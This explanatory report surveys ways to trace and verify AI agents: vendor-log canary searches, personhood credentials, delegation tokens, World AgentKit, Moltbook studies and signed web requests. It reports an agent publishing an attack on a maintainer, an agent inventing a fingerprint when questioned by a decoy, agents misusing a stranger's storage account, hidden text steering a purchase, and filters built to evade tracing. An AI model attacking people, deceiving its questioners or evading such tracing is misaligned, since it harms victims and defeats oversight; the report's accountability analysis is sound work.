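If a vendor hosted the model behind MJ Rathbun, it probably logged the session that produced the post attacking Shambaugh, but nothing in the post identified that session or the customer's account. To connect an agent to its session and account, Chocron and colleagues propose putting something recognisable where the agent will read it and having the vendor search its logs for it.

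### How the protocol works

They call the recognisable signal a canary. A victim cannot start the process alone, but reports the agent to an authority, such as a police force or a company, that has registered with the vendor in advance. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The authority places one or more canaries in content the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent that harasses one person will return to the same inbox, and an agent working through a company's staff list will reach the next name.
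2. The authority records when the agent read the canary. A message has a timestamp, while a planted file or web page needs a trigger that fires when something opens it.
3. The vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time. The authority may not know which vendor hosts the model, so it may have to ask several.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match and passes a short list to its abuse staff for review. It can then warn the operator or stop the agent itself, or disclose the account to the authority where the law allows.

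In the matplotlib case, an authority could have posted a random code in a comment on the agent's pull request. The operator had told the agent to check for mentions, so the agent's program would probably have fetched the comment and sent it to the model.

This method is more reliable than asking the agent to identify itself, because the agent doesn't have to cooperate or even notice the code. *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), by the security company Thinkst, describes a decoy server that questions agents intruding on a network. When the server requested a fingerprint that would help identify the agent's computer, one agent invented it.

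Chocron and colleagues also count text the agent has already read, so nobody has to plant anything if that text is long enough to be unique among the sessions in the window. Shambaugh's comment closing the pull request might qualify. A vendor could also search its models' output for sentences from the post attacking him. Other people may have pasted the same sentences into chatbots once the story spread, but the session in which the agent wrote the post should be the earliest. The vendor could find that session even after the agent had stopped, if the logs still existed.

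### Exact strings and patterns of meaning

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a random code, a reference number or a file name, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, so the chance that an unrelated session contains the same one is negligible. One such canary is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide, as in most accidents and many cases of unsophisticated abuse.

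An operator who is trying to hide can use software to change text before it reaches the model, so an exact string may not survive. A semantic canary is a pattern of meaning or style, such as a habit of asking rhetorical questions, an insistence on one topic, or the layout of a web page. It is more likely to survive rewording, but the vendor needs a trained classifier to detect it. It is also much less distinctive, since many unrelated conversations contain rhetorical questions.

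The authority therefore uses several semantic canaries at once. It starts with a list of n patterns that would look natural in the setting, secretly picks k of them at random, and places those. The vendor treats a session as a match if it detects at least m of the k. If each canary appears independently in a fraction q of unrelated sessions, the chance that an unrelated session matches is

P = Σ C(k, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k − j), summed from j = m to j = k

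where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j canaries out of k.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that q is 10% and that 100,000 unrelated sessions fall within the search window. Suppose also that each canary has a 90% chance, again independently, of surviving and being detected in the right session.

| Matching rule | Expected chance matches | Chance of finding the right session |
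|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 92% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.008 | 77% |

Requiring 7 of 9 canaries to match, instead of 4 of 5, reduces both chance matches and missed sessions, because having more canaries lets the vendor set a stricter threshold and still allow for some getting lost. Requiring 8 of 9 almost eliminates chance matches, but the vendor then misses the right session nearly a quarter of the time.

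Real patterns of speech are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes formally may also cite authorities and give step-by-step instructions. If the canaries always occurred together, they would be no better than a single one, and 10,000 of the 100,000 sessions would match under any of these rules. The calculation is useful for comparing rules, but it probably underestimates the number of chance matches.

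### Tests on chats, web pages and hacking tasks

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings.

The conversation tests used chats and forum threads that a small language model wrote from 42 scenarios, half of them benign, such as customer support, and half malicious, such as scams and harassment. The messages that the agent would read contained canaries. When those messages reached the model unchanged, the search found exact strings almost every time, with almost no false matches. When a second model reworded the messages first, the detection rate for exact strings fell to about 20%, although an appendix gives a survival rate of about 60%. Rewording reduced the detection of semantic canaries much less.

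The web experiment used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Many agents simplify a page before the model reads it, which can remove a canary even if the operator isn't trying to avoid being traced. Strings in the visible text survived most reliably, each at least 60% of the time under the harshest of the seven simplification methods tested. The semantic canaries were types of page design, such as pages that pressure the reader with countdown banners and claims of scarcity.

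In the cyber experiment, an agent tried to solve 15 hacking challenges by finding a hidden code on a web server. It chose its own actions and used 16 tools, so this was the most realistic of the three tests.

The table gives results for semantic canaries. "With a filter" means that another model rewrote the incoming content to remove or disguise canaries or, in chats, just reworded it. The last column is extrapolated from the measured rates.

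| Setting | Matching rule | Found without a filter | Found with a filter | False matches | Equivalent in 100,000 unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | About zero in some 7,000 pages | Possibly up to 40 |
| Hacking tasks | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84% to 97% | 3.8% | About 3,800 |

The detection rates are high, but false matches are a serious problem at a real vendor's scale. Among 100,000 sessions, a 1% error rate would flag about 1,000 innocent ones along with the guilty one. Even finding no false matches in 7,000 pages is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or about 40 in 100,000. The figure for hacking tasks comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, and Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the detector's setting after seeing the results. Forum threads were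 harder than chats because they contain more text where patterns can occur by chance. With 20 canaries, the threshold had to rise to about 13 to keep false matches near 1%, and detection fell to about 73%.

A larger test shows the same difficulty when the operator is well prepared. The filter had the full list of possible canaries, but not the authority's selection from it. The test used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, and the detector was set to falsely report each canary in 0.5% of the unmarked ones. With nine canaries, the search found 92% of marked conversations when at least two had to be detected, but only 47% when at least four did. If the false detections were independent, 100,000 unrelated sessions would produce about 90 chance matches at the lower threshold and almost none at the higher one. The authority would therefore have to choose between a search that probably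 finds the agent along with dozens of unrelated sessions and one that misses it about half the time.

Ranking the matches helps if the right session usually ranks near the top. If the agent is still active, the authority can also repeat the process with new canaries. A second independent test with a 1% error rate would reduce 1,000 false matches to about 10, and a third would probably remove those too. The protocol is therefore more promising against an agent that keeps coming back than against one that acts only once.

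Searching for exact strings seems to require a manageable amount of computation. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that comparing tokens, the numbered pieces into which a model divides text, was about twice as fast as comparing characters. The amount of work depends on how many sessions fall within the window, not on the size of the whole log, and a vendor can divide it among many machines. But 13,000 sessions is far fewer than the millions of simultaneous sessions they expect a vendor to have.

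Semantic searches need more preparation. The detector for chats uses 6,656 values from inside the model for every token, and the vendor would have to store or recompute them. At two bytes per value, 100,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens each would take about 13 terabytes. A large vendor could store that for a short window, but long agent runs would need far more. The detector for web pages doesn't need these values because it works from the text.

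### Why hiding from the search can damage the agent

An operator who filters incoming content doesn't know which canaries the authority picked, or whether a given message came from an authority. The filter has to change a great deal of ordinary content as a result. The authority can use canaries that the agent needs for its task, such as the name of a file it has to open, so that changing them disrupts the agent's work.

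Secrecy alone gives limited protection. In one of Chocron and colleagues' examples, the authority picks 25 canaries from a list of 50, and the vendor needs to find 18. A filter that removes 8 of the 50 prevents this only if all 8 are among the 25, which has a probability of C(25, 8) / C(50, 8), or about 0.2% (they give 0.38%, using an approximation). But a filter that removed half the list would almost always succeed, so the protocol then depends on how badly such broad removal would damage the agent.

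The best evidence that it does comes from the hacking tasks that used exact strings. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without a filter, but only 4 with a filter designed to remove canaries. Even then, between 50% and 77% of the strings got through, depending on where they were. An operator using that filter would have gained little and lost most of the agent's usefulness.

The evidence that filtering harms the agent is much weaker for semantic canaries. In one comparison with five canaries, the agent solved 21% of its tasks without a filter and 25% with the better-informed filter. Each figure comes from only 28 sessions, so the difference is probably noise, and it does not show that filtering harmed the agent. The agent also ran on a small, 9-billion-parameter model. A more capable filter might do less damage, but a more capable authority might write canaries that are harder to separate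 from the task. The tests don't show which side would benefit more.

### Agents that run outside a vendor's logs

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no vendor logs to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. They argue that even sophisticated attackers accept the risk of using a vendor because they want the best models. Their examples include a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. However, in a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers may in the future run sophisticated operations from an open model on private machines, where no vendor or cloud company can reach them.

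Past attacks by well-resourced groups show that some dangerous operators use vendors' models. This is less reassuring about harassment, because writing an abusive post does not require the best model available, so an operator could do without a vendor's model and lose little. Many would probably still use one for convenience, especially if they did not expect the agent to hurt anyone.

An agent that uses models from several vendors is harder to trace, but tracing it is still possible. One attacker combined Claude Code with an OpenAI model to break into Mexican government bodies, and MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between providers. If the agent reads an exact string, any vendor whose model processes it can find the session, and the authority needs only one of them to answer. If the agent reads semantic canaries instead, each vendor may see too few of them to reach the threshold. Mittelsteadt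 and colleagues point out more generally that any one company might not see enough of an attack spread across vendors to recognise it.

They propose an exchange through which model vendors, cloud companies and others would share signs of malicious agents. This could in principle let vendors combine partial matches, but it would also spread sensitive customer information among more companies. They also suggest that an invisible watermark in an agent's text, if the vendor uses one, might reveal which vendor to ask. The watermark would not identify the account, because text generated for every customer of the same model would carry the same mark.

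Investigators would also need to compare records from different companies. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, with digital signatures. A signature can show that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was complete or true to begin with. The format is a draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

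All of this depends on the logs still existing. Chocron and colleagues require only a temporary log and search a short window, so a vendor would not have to keep every conversation indefinitely. But a victim may take weeks to notice the harm or persuade an authority to act. If the vendor has deleted the logs by then, the authority can only plant new canaries and hope that the agent is still running. If a customer's contract prevents the vendor from storing prompts, there would be nothing to search in either case.

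### Who may request a search

To find one session, the vendor has to search every customer's sessions in the time window. If the vendor has an exact string to look for, software can run the search, and staff need to review only the sessions that contain the string. A semantic search is more intrusive because staff may have to review many innocent sessions to find the right one.

The same method could identify someone who has done no harm. A government could put an unusual phrase in a document that it expected a journalist to obtain, wait for her to have an AI model summarise it, and then ask the vendor to identify her account. Chocron and colleagues recognise the danger of surveillance and retaliation, so they want vendors to authenticate, log and review every request before disclosing anyone's identity. These safeguards would stop strangers from using the system but offer less protection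 against a government with power over the vendor.

Allowing only the police to make requests would make misuse less likely, but it would also exclude many cases where the protocol works best. If a misconfigured agent is overloading a company's servers, for example, the company needs someone to switch it off the same day. Platforms such as GitHub would be sensible authorities for these cases, since they can place a canary and record when an agent fetches it.

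The vendor could also warn the operator without telling the platform or the victim who the operator is. A warning would be enough for many accidents, and a mistaken one does little harm. The vendor could therefore reasonably send a warning on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend an account or disclose a name.

The protocol also assumes that the vendor will search honestly, which is harder to rely on when the vendor's own agents are under suspicion. In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials that both companies found worked much like a canary, but OpenAI still controlled the agents' records. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that Hugging Face had asked for the records and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them. The protocol gives an outside authority no way to check a vendor's answer in such a case.

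### Has any vendor adopted it?

No model vendor appears to have announced that it uses the protocol or accepts such requests. Vendors do have some of the necessary parts. They already keep logs and run small classifiers on model traffic to catch misuse, as Chocron and colleagues point out. Anthropic itself detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But vendors still lack an agreed way for outsiders to send them a signal and a time to search for.

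The closest products in use detect agents without tracing them to an account. Thinkst released its decoy server to customers in September 2026 and says that agents interacted with it in all of its own tests. From an alert, a company learns that an agent is on its network, and perhaps something about the machine it runs on, but Thinkst describes no link to a model vendor's logs.

A research decoy suggests how difficult it can be to catch an agent without knowing where it will go. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a server that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, left open to attackers. The group planted instructions that only a language model was likely to follow and measured how quickly visitors replied. By early 2026 the server had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts but only 14 possible AI agents, three of which passed both tests. Most of the traffic was probably routine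 scanning of easy targets, so the low number does not show how common such agents are elsewhere. It does suggest that a canary works better in a place the agent has already visited than on a random server.

### From an account to a person

Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may belong to an agent provider or another victim. OpenAI's agents used a stranger's storage account during the Hugging Face intrusion, and an operator could similarly use a stolen account at a model vendor.

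The vendor can suspend the account without knowing who is behind it, which would stop the agent until the operator opened another account or changed vendors. Holding the operator responsible requires a name, and whether the vendor has a reliable one depends on what it checked at signup. A vendor that asked only for an email address and accepted a prepaid card might be able to tell investigators little more than GitHub could.

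## Verifying the person behind an agent

Checks on the person behind an agent can establish three separate facts: that a real person is behind an account, who that person is, and that they authorised a particular agent to do a particular thing. A bank that has seen a customer's passport knows who she is, but not whether she told an agent to send $900 to a stranger.

### Proving that someone is a person without naming them

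A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing anything else about themselves. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe a possible system in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The design assumes that AI cannot pass as a human offline or break modern cryptography.

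To enrol, a person shows the issuer some evidence that originally required a step in the physical world, such as a passport. The issuer checks that she has not already received a credential and then places one on her phone. When she joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum she holds a valid credential without showing which one. In a common design, the phone also sends a code:

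code = H(secret, name of site)

Here the secret never leaves her phone, and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proof also shows that the phone computed the code correctly. Her phone always produces the same code for the same forum, so the forum can detect an attempt to open a second account. A shop receives a different code, and the two sites can't tell that both codes are hers. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. They also want credentials to expire or need regular renewal, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

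She could attach the same kind of proof to her agent. If the agent misbehaved, a site could suspend her credential and refuse any other agent she backed with it. GitHub could then have kept MJ Rathbun's operator from simply registering again after it suspended the agent's account. But Shambaugh still would not have learned the operator's name, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't give a victim anyone to sue.

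Ordinary identity verification provides a name. A company asks for an identity document, a selfie or a video call, and keeps some record of the result, which leaves it with sensitive documents to protect. The checks are also becoming easier to fool. Criminals can buy photographs of people holding their passports, and AI-generated faces can pass some live video checks. Even a correct name doesn't show that the person gave the agent permission to act.

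### Proving that the person gave permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check permission using two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar app read her flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who she is, and many "log in with" buttons use it.

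These standards fit agents badly without changes. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program is contacting one service, assumptions that often don't hold for agents. Developers often respond by letting the agent reuse the person's login, as Comet does, or by giving it a key with very broad access. In either case, the service can't determine what the person allowed.

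The proposal from South and colleagues uses three tokens, which are digitally signed records that a service can verify:

- The user token comes from an identity provider, the company that handles the login, and identifies the person.
- The agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, connects the other two and sets out what the agent may do, for how long, and how to check whether she has cancelled the permission.

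### Fifty dollars at one shop for one day

Suppose the customer who needs printer ink lets her agent spend up to $50 at one shop for a day. She logs in to her identity provider, registers the agent and types her limits in plain English. A language model turns them into a structured rule, which she reviews before signing. South and colleagues want the limits translated this way because ordinary software can enforce a structured rule exactly, while a model can misread an instruction or follow hidden text on a web page.

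| Contents of the delegation token | What the shop can verify |
|---|---|
| Reference to the customer's user token | An identity provider that the shop trusts has vouched for her |
| Reference to the agent token | The agent making the request is the one she registered |
| Purchases at this shop only | The request is a purchase, and the token names this shop |
| $50 in total | This order and any earlier ones add up to no more than $50 |
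| 9 a.m. Tuesday to 9 a.m. Wednesday | The permission is still valid |
| Address for cancellations | She has not withdrawn the permission |
| Her digital signature | Nobody has changed the terms since she signed |

At 10 a.m. the agent buys a $15 pack of ink. In the afternoon, hidden text in a product photo causes it to try to order a $300 pack, and the shop refuses because the total would be $315, which is over her limit. A $30 order would have gone through. The limit caps what she can lose but doesn't stop the agent from making mistakes within it. Tang and Saadé recommend adjusting an agent's permission as its behaviour changes, and the $300 attempt would be a good reason to cancel the token.

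The shop can keep the running total because the token names only that shop. If the customer had allowed the agent to use ten shops, each would see only its own sales, and she could lose $500 unless a card company or another payment service tracked the total across all ten.

The audit record would hold the token, the agent's identifier, and the time and amount of each order, including the one the shop refused. It would show that the customer let this agent spend up to $50 at this shop on that day. It would not normally hold her original request, the agent's reasoning or the product page the agent read. If she complained about the $30 pack, the record would show that she had permitted the purchase but not that she wanted it.

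The record is also only as reliable as the identity provider's checks. South and colleagues accept an email account as one way to establish the customer's identity. That is convenient, but an investigator might then trace a valid token to an email account that anyone could have opened.

An agent's spending is easier to limit with a rule than its publishing. A delegation token for MJ Rathbun could have listed GitHub and the agent's blog as places it was allowed to post, and the attack on Shambaugh would have stayed within that permission, because a rule about where an agent may post doesn't distinguish a progress report from an attack. The token could still have connected the post to whoever signed the token, a link Shambaugh didn't have.

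Sub-agents complicate the scheme further because the shop needs proof of each step that passed the customer's permission to the agent making the request. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives a sample token for an email assistant that lasts 24 hours and covers a single step, from the user to the agent. According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format carried a verifiable chain of delegation as of April 2026.

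### What companies had deployed by late 2026

One of the most prominent systems comes from World, an identity company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman and known for scanning people's irises with a device called an orb. In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets people delegate their verified World ID to their agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). World later opened AgentKit to more individuals (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit*).

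One customer, the search service Exa, describes the check in its documentation, *World AgentKit*. When an agent requests a search without an account, Exa asks for payment and also sends it a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with the key of a digital wallet that its operator has registered with World. Exa then looks up the wallet in a list on World's blockchain and finds an anonymous number for the person behind it. Each person gets 100 free searches a month, however many agents they run.

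Exa's check stops people from collecting the free searches repeatedly, but it doesn't keep anonymous agents out, because an unregistered agent can pay instead. The check verifies only that a unique person is behind the agent. Exa doesn't learn the person's name or what they asked the agent to do.

The anonymous number may also weaken privacy. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the current World ID creates a separate proof for each site, so sites can't match their visitors. But Exa's documentation describes a shared list that any site using AgentKit can consult. If the list returns the same number to every site, two sites could tell that the same person's agents had visited both, although neither would know the person's name.

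Other uses are closer to checking permission. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported in April that the software companies Okta and Vercel were working with World on tools to confirm that a person had approved certain actions by AI systems. DocuSign was testing World ID for digital signatures, and Zoom planned to use it against impersonation on video calls. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that in October World launched tools for banks that include agent verification.

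About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. These figures don't show how many had linked an agent. World offers three levels of verification, by selfie, government identity document or iris scan, and each company chooses which to require. A selfie is much weaker evidence than an iris scan that a person is real and has not enrolled before, so the total gives little indication of how many people have passed a strict check.

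### People who pose as agents

Moltbook, the social network where MJ Rathbun spent time, is meant for agents, so it has the reverse problem of keeping people from posting. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a report in MIT Technology Review that people posing as bots had written many of Moltbook's viral comments. Researchers told The Decoder that anyone running OpenClaw can order their agent to publish an exact text, so an operator doesn't even have to impersonate an agent.

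In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much people influenced activity on Moltbook. The study's best-known result is that 54.8% of accounts with at least five posts had posting times that suggested human influence. This figure is easy to misread as the share of Moltbook's activity that came from humans posing as bots.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. OpenClaw agents usually check the site on a timer, every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would break the rhythm. The study measures regularity with the coefficient of variation:

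CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classed accounts by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Accounts with a CoV below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours have a CoV of about 0.16, while gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 12, 0.2 and 7.6 hours have a CoV of about 1.2, although both sets average four hours. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group made up just under 10% of all accounts in the study.

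As with MJ Rathbun's activity record, regular timing can't rule out instructions from a person. Irregular timing is also poor evidence that a person was involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still operating near the end of its data collection and found that 99 were irregular, even though their typical gaps were under four minutes. One of them typically acted every 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. The study used a lower threshold for irregularity than Li did and also counted comments, which Li excluded because agents often write them in reply to others. Its findings therefore don't directly refute Li's estimate, but they make irregular timing a much less convincing sign of human influence.

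Li's main test of the method came from a security breach, after which Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, which Li takes as confirmation that human-operated accounts came back first. But elsewhere Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular accounts after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did. Since operators had to restore their agents' access, an early return mainly suggests an attentive operator. Li also had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

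Security researchers found through the breach that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

Moltbook has also tried to verify that its members are AI. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed this verification to run spam campaigns. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the check also briefly suspended eudaemon_0, an account that averaged a comment every two and a half minutes and was very probably automated.

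Proving that no person is involved is harder than proving that one is, because a person can always have a program answer a test meant to exclude people. Moltbook would improve accountability more by verifying the people who operate its agents, whether or not they write the posts themselves.

### Anonymity

Identity checks could seriously harm people who depend on anonymity, such as dissidents under authoritarian governments. Many ordinary users also have good reasons to hide their names, for example when they ask about an illness or criticise an employer. Adler and colleagues reply that a personhood credential reveals neither a name nor a browsing history. This is a good answer to the technical objection, but people who don't trust the system may still censor themselves. A government could also deny credentials to its critics, and readers might dismiss posts by anyone without one.

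The same privacy that protects a dissident from the police would also protect the operator of a harmful agent. If nobody can connect a credential to a name, Shambaugh could not use one to identify MJ Rathbun's operator.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a compromise in which an agent carries a pseudonym that a third-party registry can link to a legally responsible person. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process after an agent causes harm. Shambaugh could have used this process to seek the name of the person responsible for the agent. Any government that controls the courts and can define criticism as harm could also use it to identify people whose agents criticize the government.

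Hadfield and colleagues would require stricter identification for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. That makes the compromise easier to accept for spending than for speech. A customer who buys ink has usually already given the shop her name and address, so she loses little by being identified, while someone posting under a pseudonym may lose their only protection. But the attack on Shambaugh was speech, so a rule that exempted speech would not have helped him.

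### People without documents

About 850 million people have no official identification, and an estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. The proposed remedy is to have several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, and to leave basic services open to people who have not verified themselves.

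That remedy conflicts with another part of the same proposal. Adler and colleagues expect trustworthy operators to verify their agents voluntarily, which would make the remaining unverified agents look suspicious. A site would have a reason to turn those agents away, and it couldn't tell an honest refugee's agent from a fraudster's. Verification could become very hard to do without, even if it stayed optional. World's iris scan avoids the need for documents, but a person has to reach an orb to be scanned. In April, World was planning to put an orb within about ten minutes of most residents of San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, which would do little to help people in a refugee camp.

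### Selling or lending a credential

People can sell or lend their credentials, and an iris scan doesn't prevent this because the seller was present at enrolment. Regular renewal makes a sold credential less useful, and the limit of one credential per person makes large schemes expensive. A spammer who wants 1,000 verified accounts would have to find roughly 1,000 people willing to sell.

But a single agent like MJ Rathbun needs only one borrowed credential. Lending may also be harder to notice on a site that allows agents, because software normally uses a person's credential there. Worse, a successful trace would lead to whoever sold the credential, perhaps for a few dollars, and that person could take the blame for an agent they had never heard of.

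### The power of issuers

An issuer decides who can prove that they are a person, and may hold sensitive information about everyone it has enrolled. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, recommend independent audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. But each additional issuer weakens the limit on how many credentials one person can hold. If a site accepts five issuers, an operator it has banned could return four times with a new credential. They consider this a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a single gatekeeper. For most sites it probably is, because free email addresses give an operator far more than four new attempts.

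World is an example of an issuer whose commercial interests can complicate its role. Altman's OpenAI sells agents, and as agents spread, more sites have a reason to buy checks from World, his other company. The World Foundation also raised $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*), so investors may profit if more sites require a World ID. World has been making its protocol open-source, so any app can adopt it and outsiders can inspect it for hidden flaws. But this doesn't help someone World refuses to enrol if the sites they need accept no other issuer.

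## Registering agents and having them identify themselves

Even after verifying a person, a website can't recognise her agent on a later visit unless the agent has an identifier, a label or cryptographic key that it presents wherever it goes. Registration adds a record of who is responsible for the agent, and others can consult that record under set rules. Aircraft, for example, have a tail number that anyone can read, and an aviation authority keeps a record of who owns each plane.

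### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as a unique string with information attached. The string refers to an instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system, rather than to the product, because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently if an attacker hijacks one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a link to a person or company and certificates about what the agent may do. The table applies the main entries to MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

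| Entry | What it would show | In MJ Rathbun's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model and its test results | Out of date whenever the operator switched models |
| Provider | The company that runs the agent for its users | None, because the operator ran free software |
| Responsible party | Who answers for the agent, perhaps visible only to authorities | The name Shambaugh could not find |
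| Permissions | The agent's tools and how far it may act unsupervised | Posting on GitHub and a blog without approval |
| Incident record | Earlier complaints about the agent, its user or the same system | The attack, for the next maintainer to see |
| Related agents | Agents that created it or that it created | Any helpers it had started |

Writing such an entry is easy, but a website also needs a reason to believe it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list four conditions: the ID wasn't altered in transit, it comes from its supposed author, it belongs to this agent and not to one that copied it, and the website trusts the author. Cryptography can largely ensure the first three, but not the last. A large agent provider has a reputation to lose if it writes false entries. MJ Rathbun's operator would have written the agent's entries alone and anonymously, with no such reputation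 at stake.

An outside certifier could check the entries, but certifiers can be careless too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, gives the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Sites with bad practices have more to gain from a certificate, so a certifier that checks little will tend to attract them.

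Some entries are also dangerous to publish. An agent's instructions may include private details about its user, and an attacker who obtained a record of the services it visits would know where to plant hostile text for it to read. *IDs for AI Systems* would therefore let different readers see different entries, and perhaps let only government authorities see the user's identity. It recommends only limited experiments at first, mainly with agents that move money or contact people.

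### Signing a web request

The most developed technical form of an agent identifier is Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. Meunier (2025), an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, announced early drafts in May 2025 as a way to authenticate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The current version, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, also covers AI assistants. If Perplexity adopted it for Comet's Assistant, a visit to Amazon would go like this:

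1. Perplexity generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but cannot produce them.
2. Perplexity publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the Assistant opens a product page, its software signs a short text that includes Amazon's address, the time, an expiry time and the web address that leads to the public key. The signature travels with the request.
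4. Amazon fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
5. If the signature is valid, Amazon knows that someone holding a key that Perplexity publishes signed the request. Amazon then decides whether to let the Assistant in.

This would fix two weaknesses of the user-agent string, the line of text that identified Comet as Chrome. Other programs can copy that string, but they can't sign requests without the private key. Perplexity could also sign only the Assistant's requests, not those from the customer's own clicks, so Amazon could tell the two apart within one browser. Perplexity would have to keep the private key on its servers, though. If every copy of Comet contained the key, any customer could extract it and sign any request.

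A valid signature doesn't identify the operator. In the Comet example, it would identify Perplexity and not the customer. Meunier and Major warn that a signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised its request. They advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use the key to track that person. MJ Rathbun's operator could have published a key on the agent's own blog, but GitHub would then have known only that the same agent had posted on Tuesday and Friday. The operator could also have abandoned that address at any time and started again with a new one.

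Signatures give only limited evidence of what an agent did. The minimum signature covers the website's address but not the page or the content of the message. Anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the content. Without the digest, a signed request to GitHub would not prove which words the agent had posted. The proposal also has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The owner can stop publishing the key, but other sites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies.

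### Standards status and use

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it on 1 September 2026 as a draft intended for the standards track. The draft, by Meunier and Major, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The group was due to send its specifications to the IETF's steering group by the end of April 2026, according to the blog explainer *web-bot-auth*, but the September draft had not reached that stage.

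Companies can adopt the standard before it is final. Programmers have written public implementations in several languages, Cloudflare runs a demonstration server, and the September draft accommodates deployments that still send signatures in an older format. The two editors work at Cloudflare and Google, and according to the blog explainer, an Amazon employee is helping write a companion draft. Companies that large could make signing common by rewarding it on their own services.

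A count of signed requests is a poor measure of how many agents disclose themselves. Most web requests carry no signature, but most people browsing the web have no reason to sign anything. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or trying to hide. Disclosure also has two audiences, the people who read what an agent writes and the software that receives its requests, so anyone reporting a figure for disclosure has to specify which audience they mean. MJ Rathbun told people on its website that it was an AI agent. Comet's users knew they were using an agent, but nothing in its requests showed Amazon's software that an agent had sent them.

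### Open and sealed registers

A signature leads to a web address, but somebody still has to connect that address to a responsible person. The companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), partly addresses this by having an agent's provider publish a card with the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate, and keys. A registry is a list of addresses that websites can look up. The June version reuses the fields that apps already use to register with login services. The design is open and voluntary, and private companies can run it. But the provider is describing its own agent, so the card is only as reliable as the provider.

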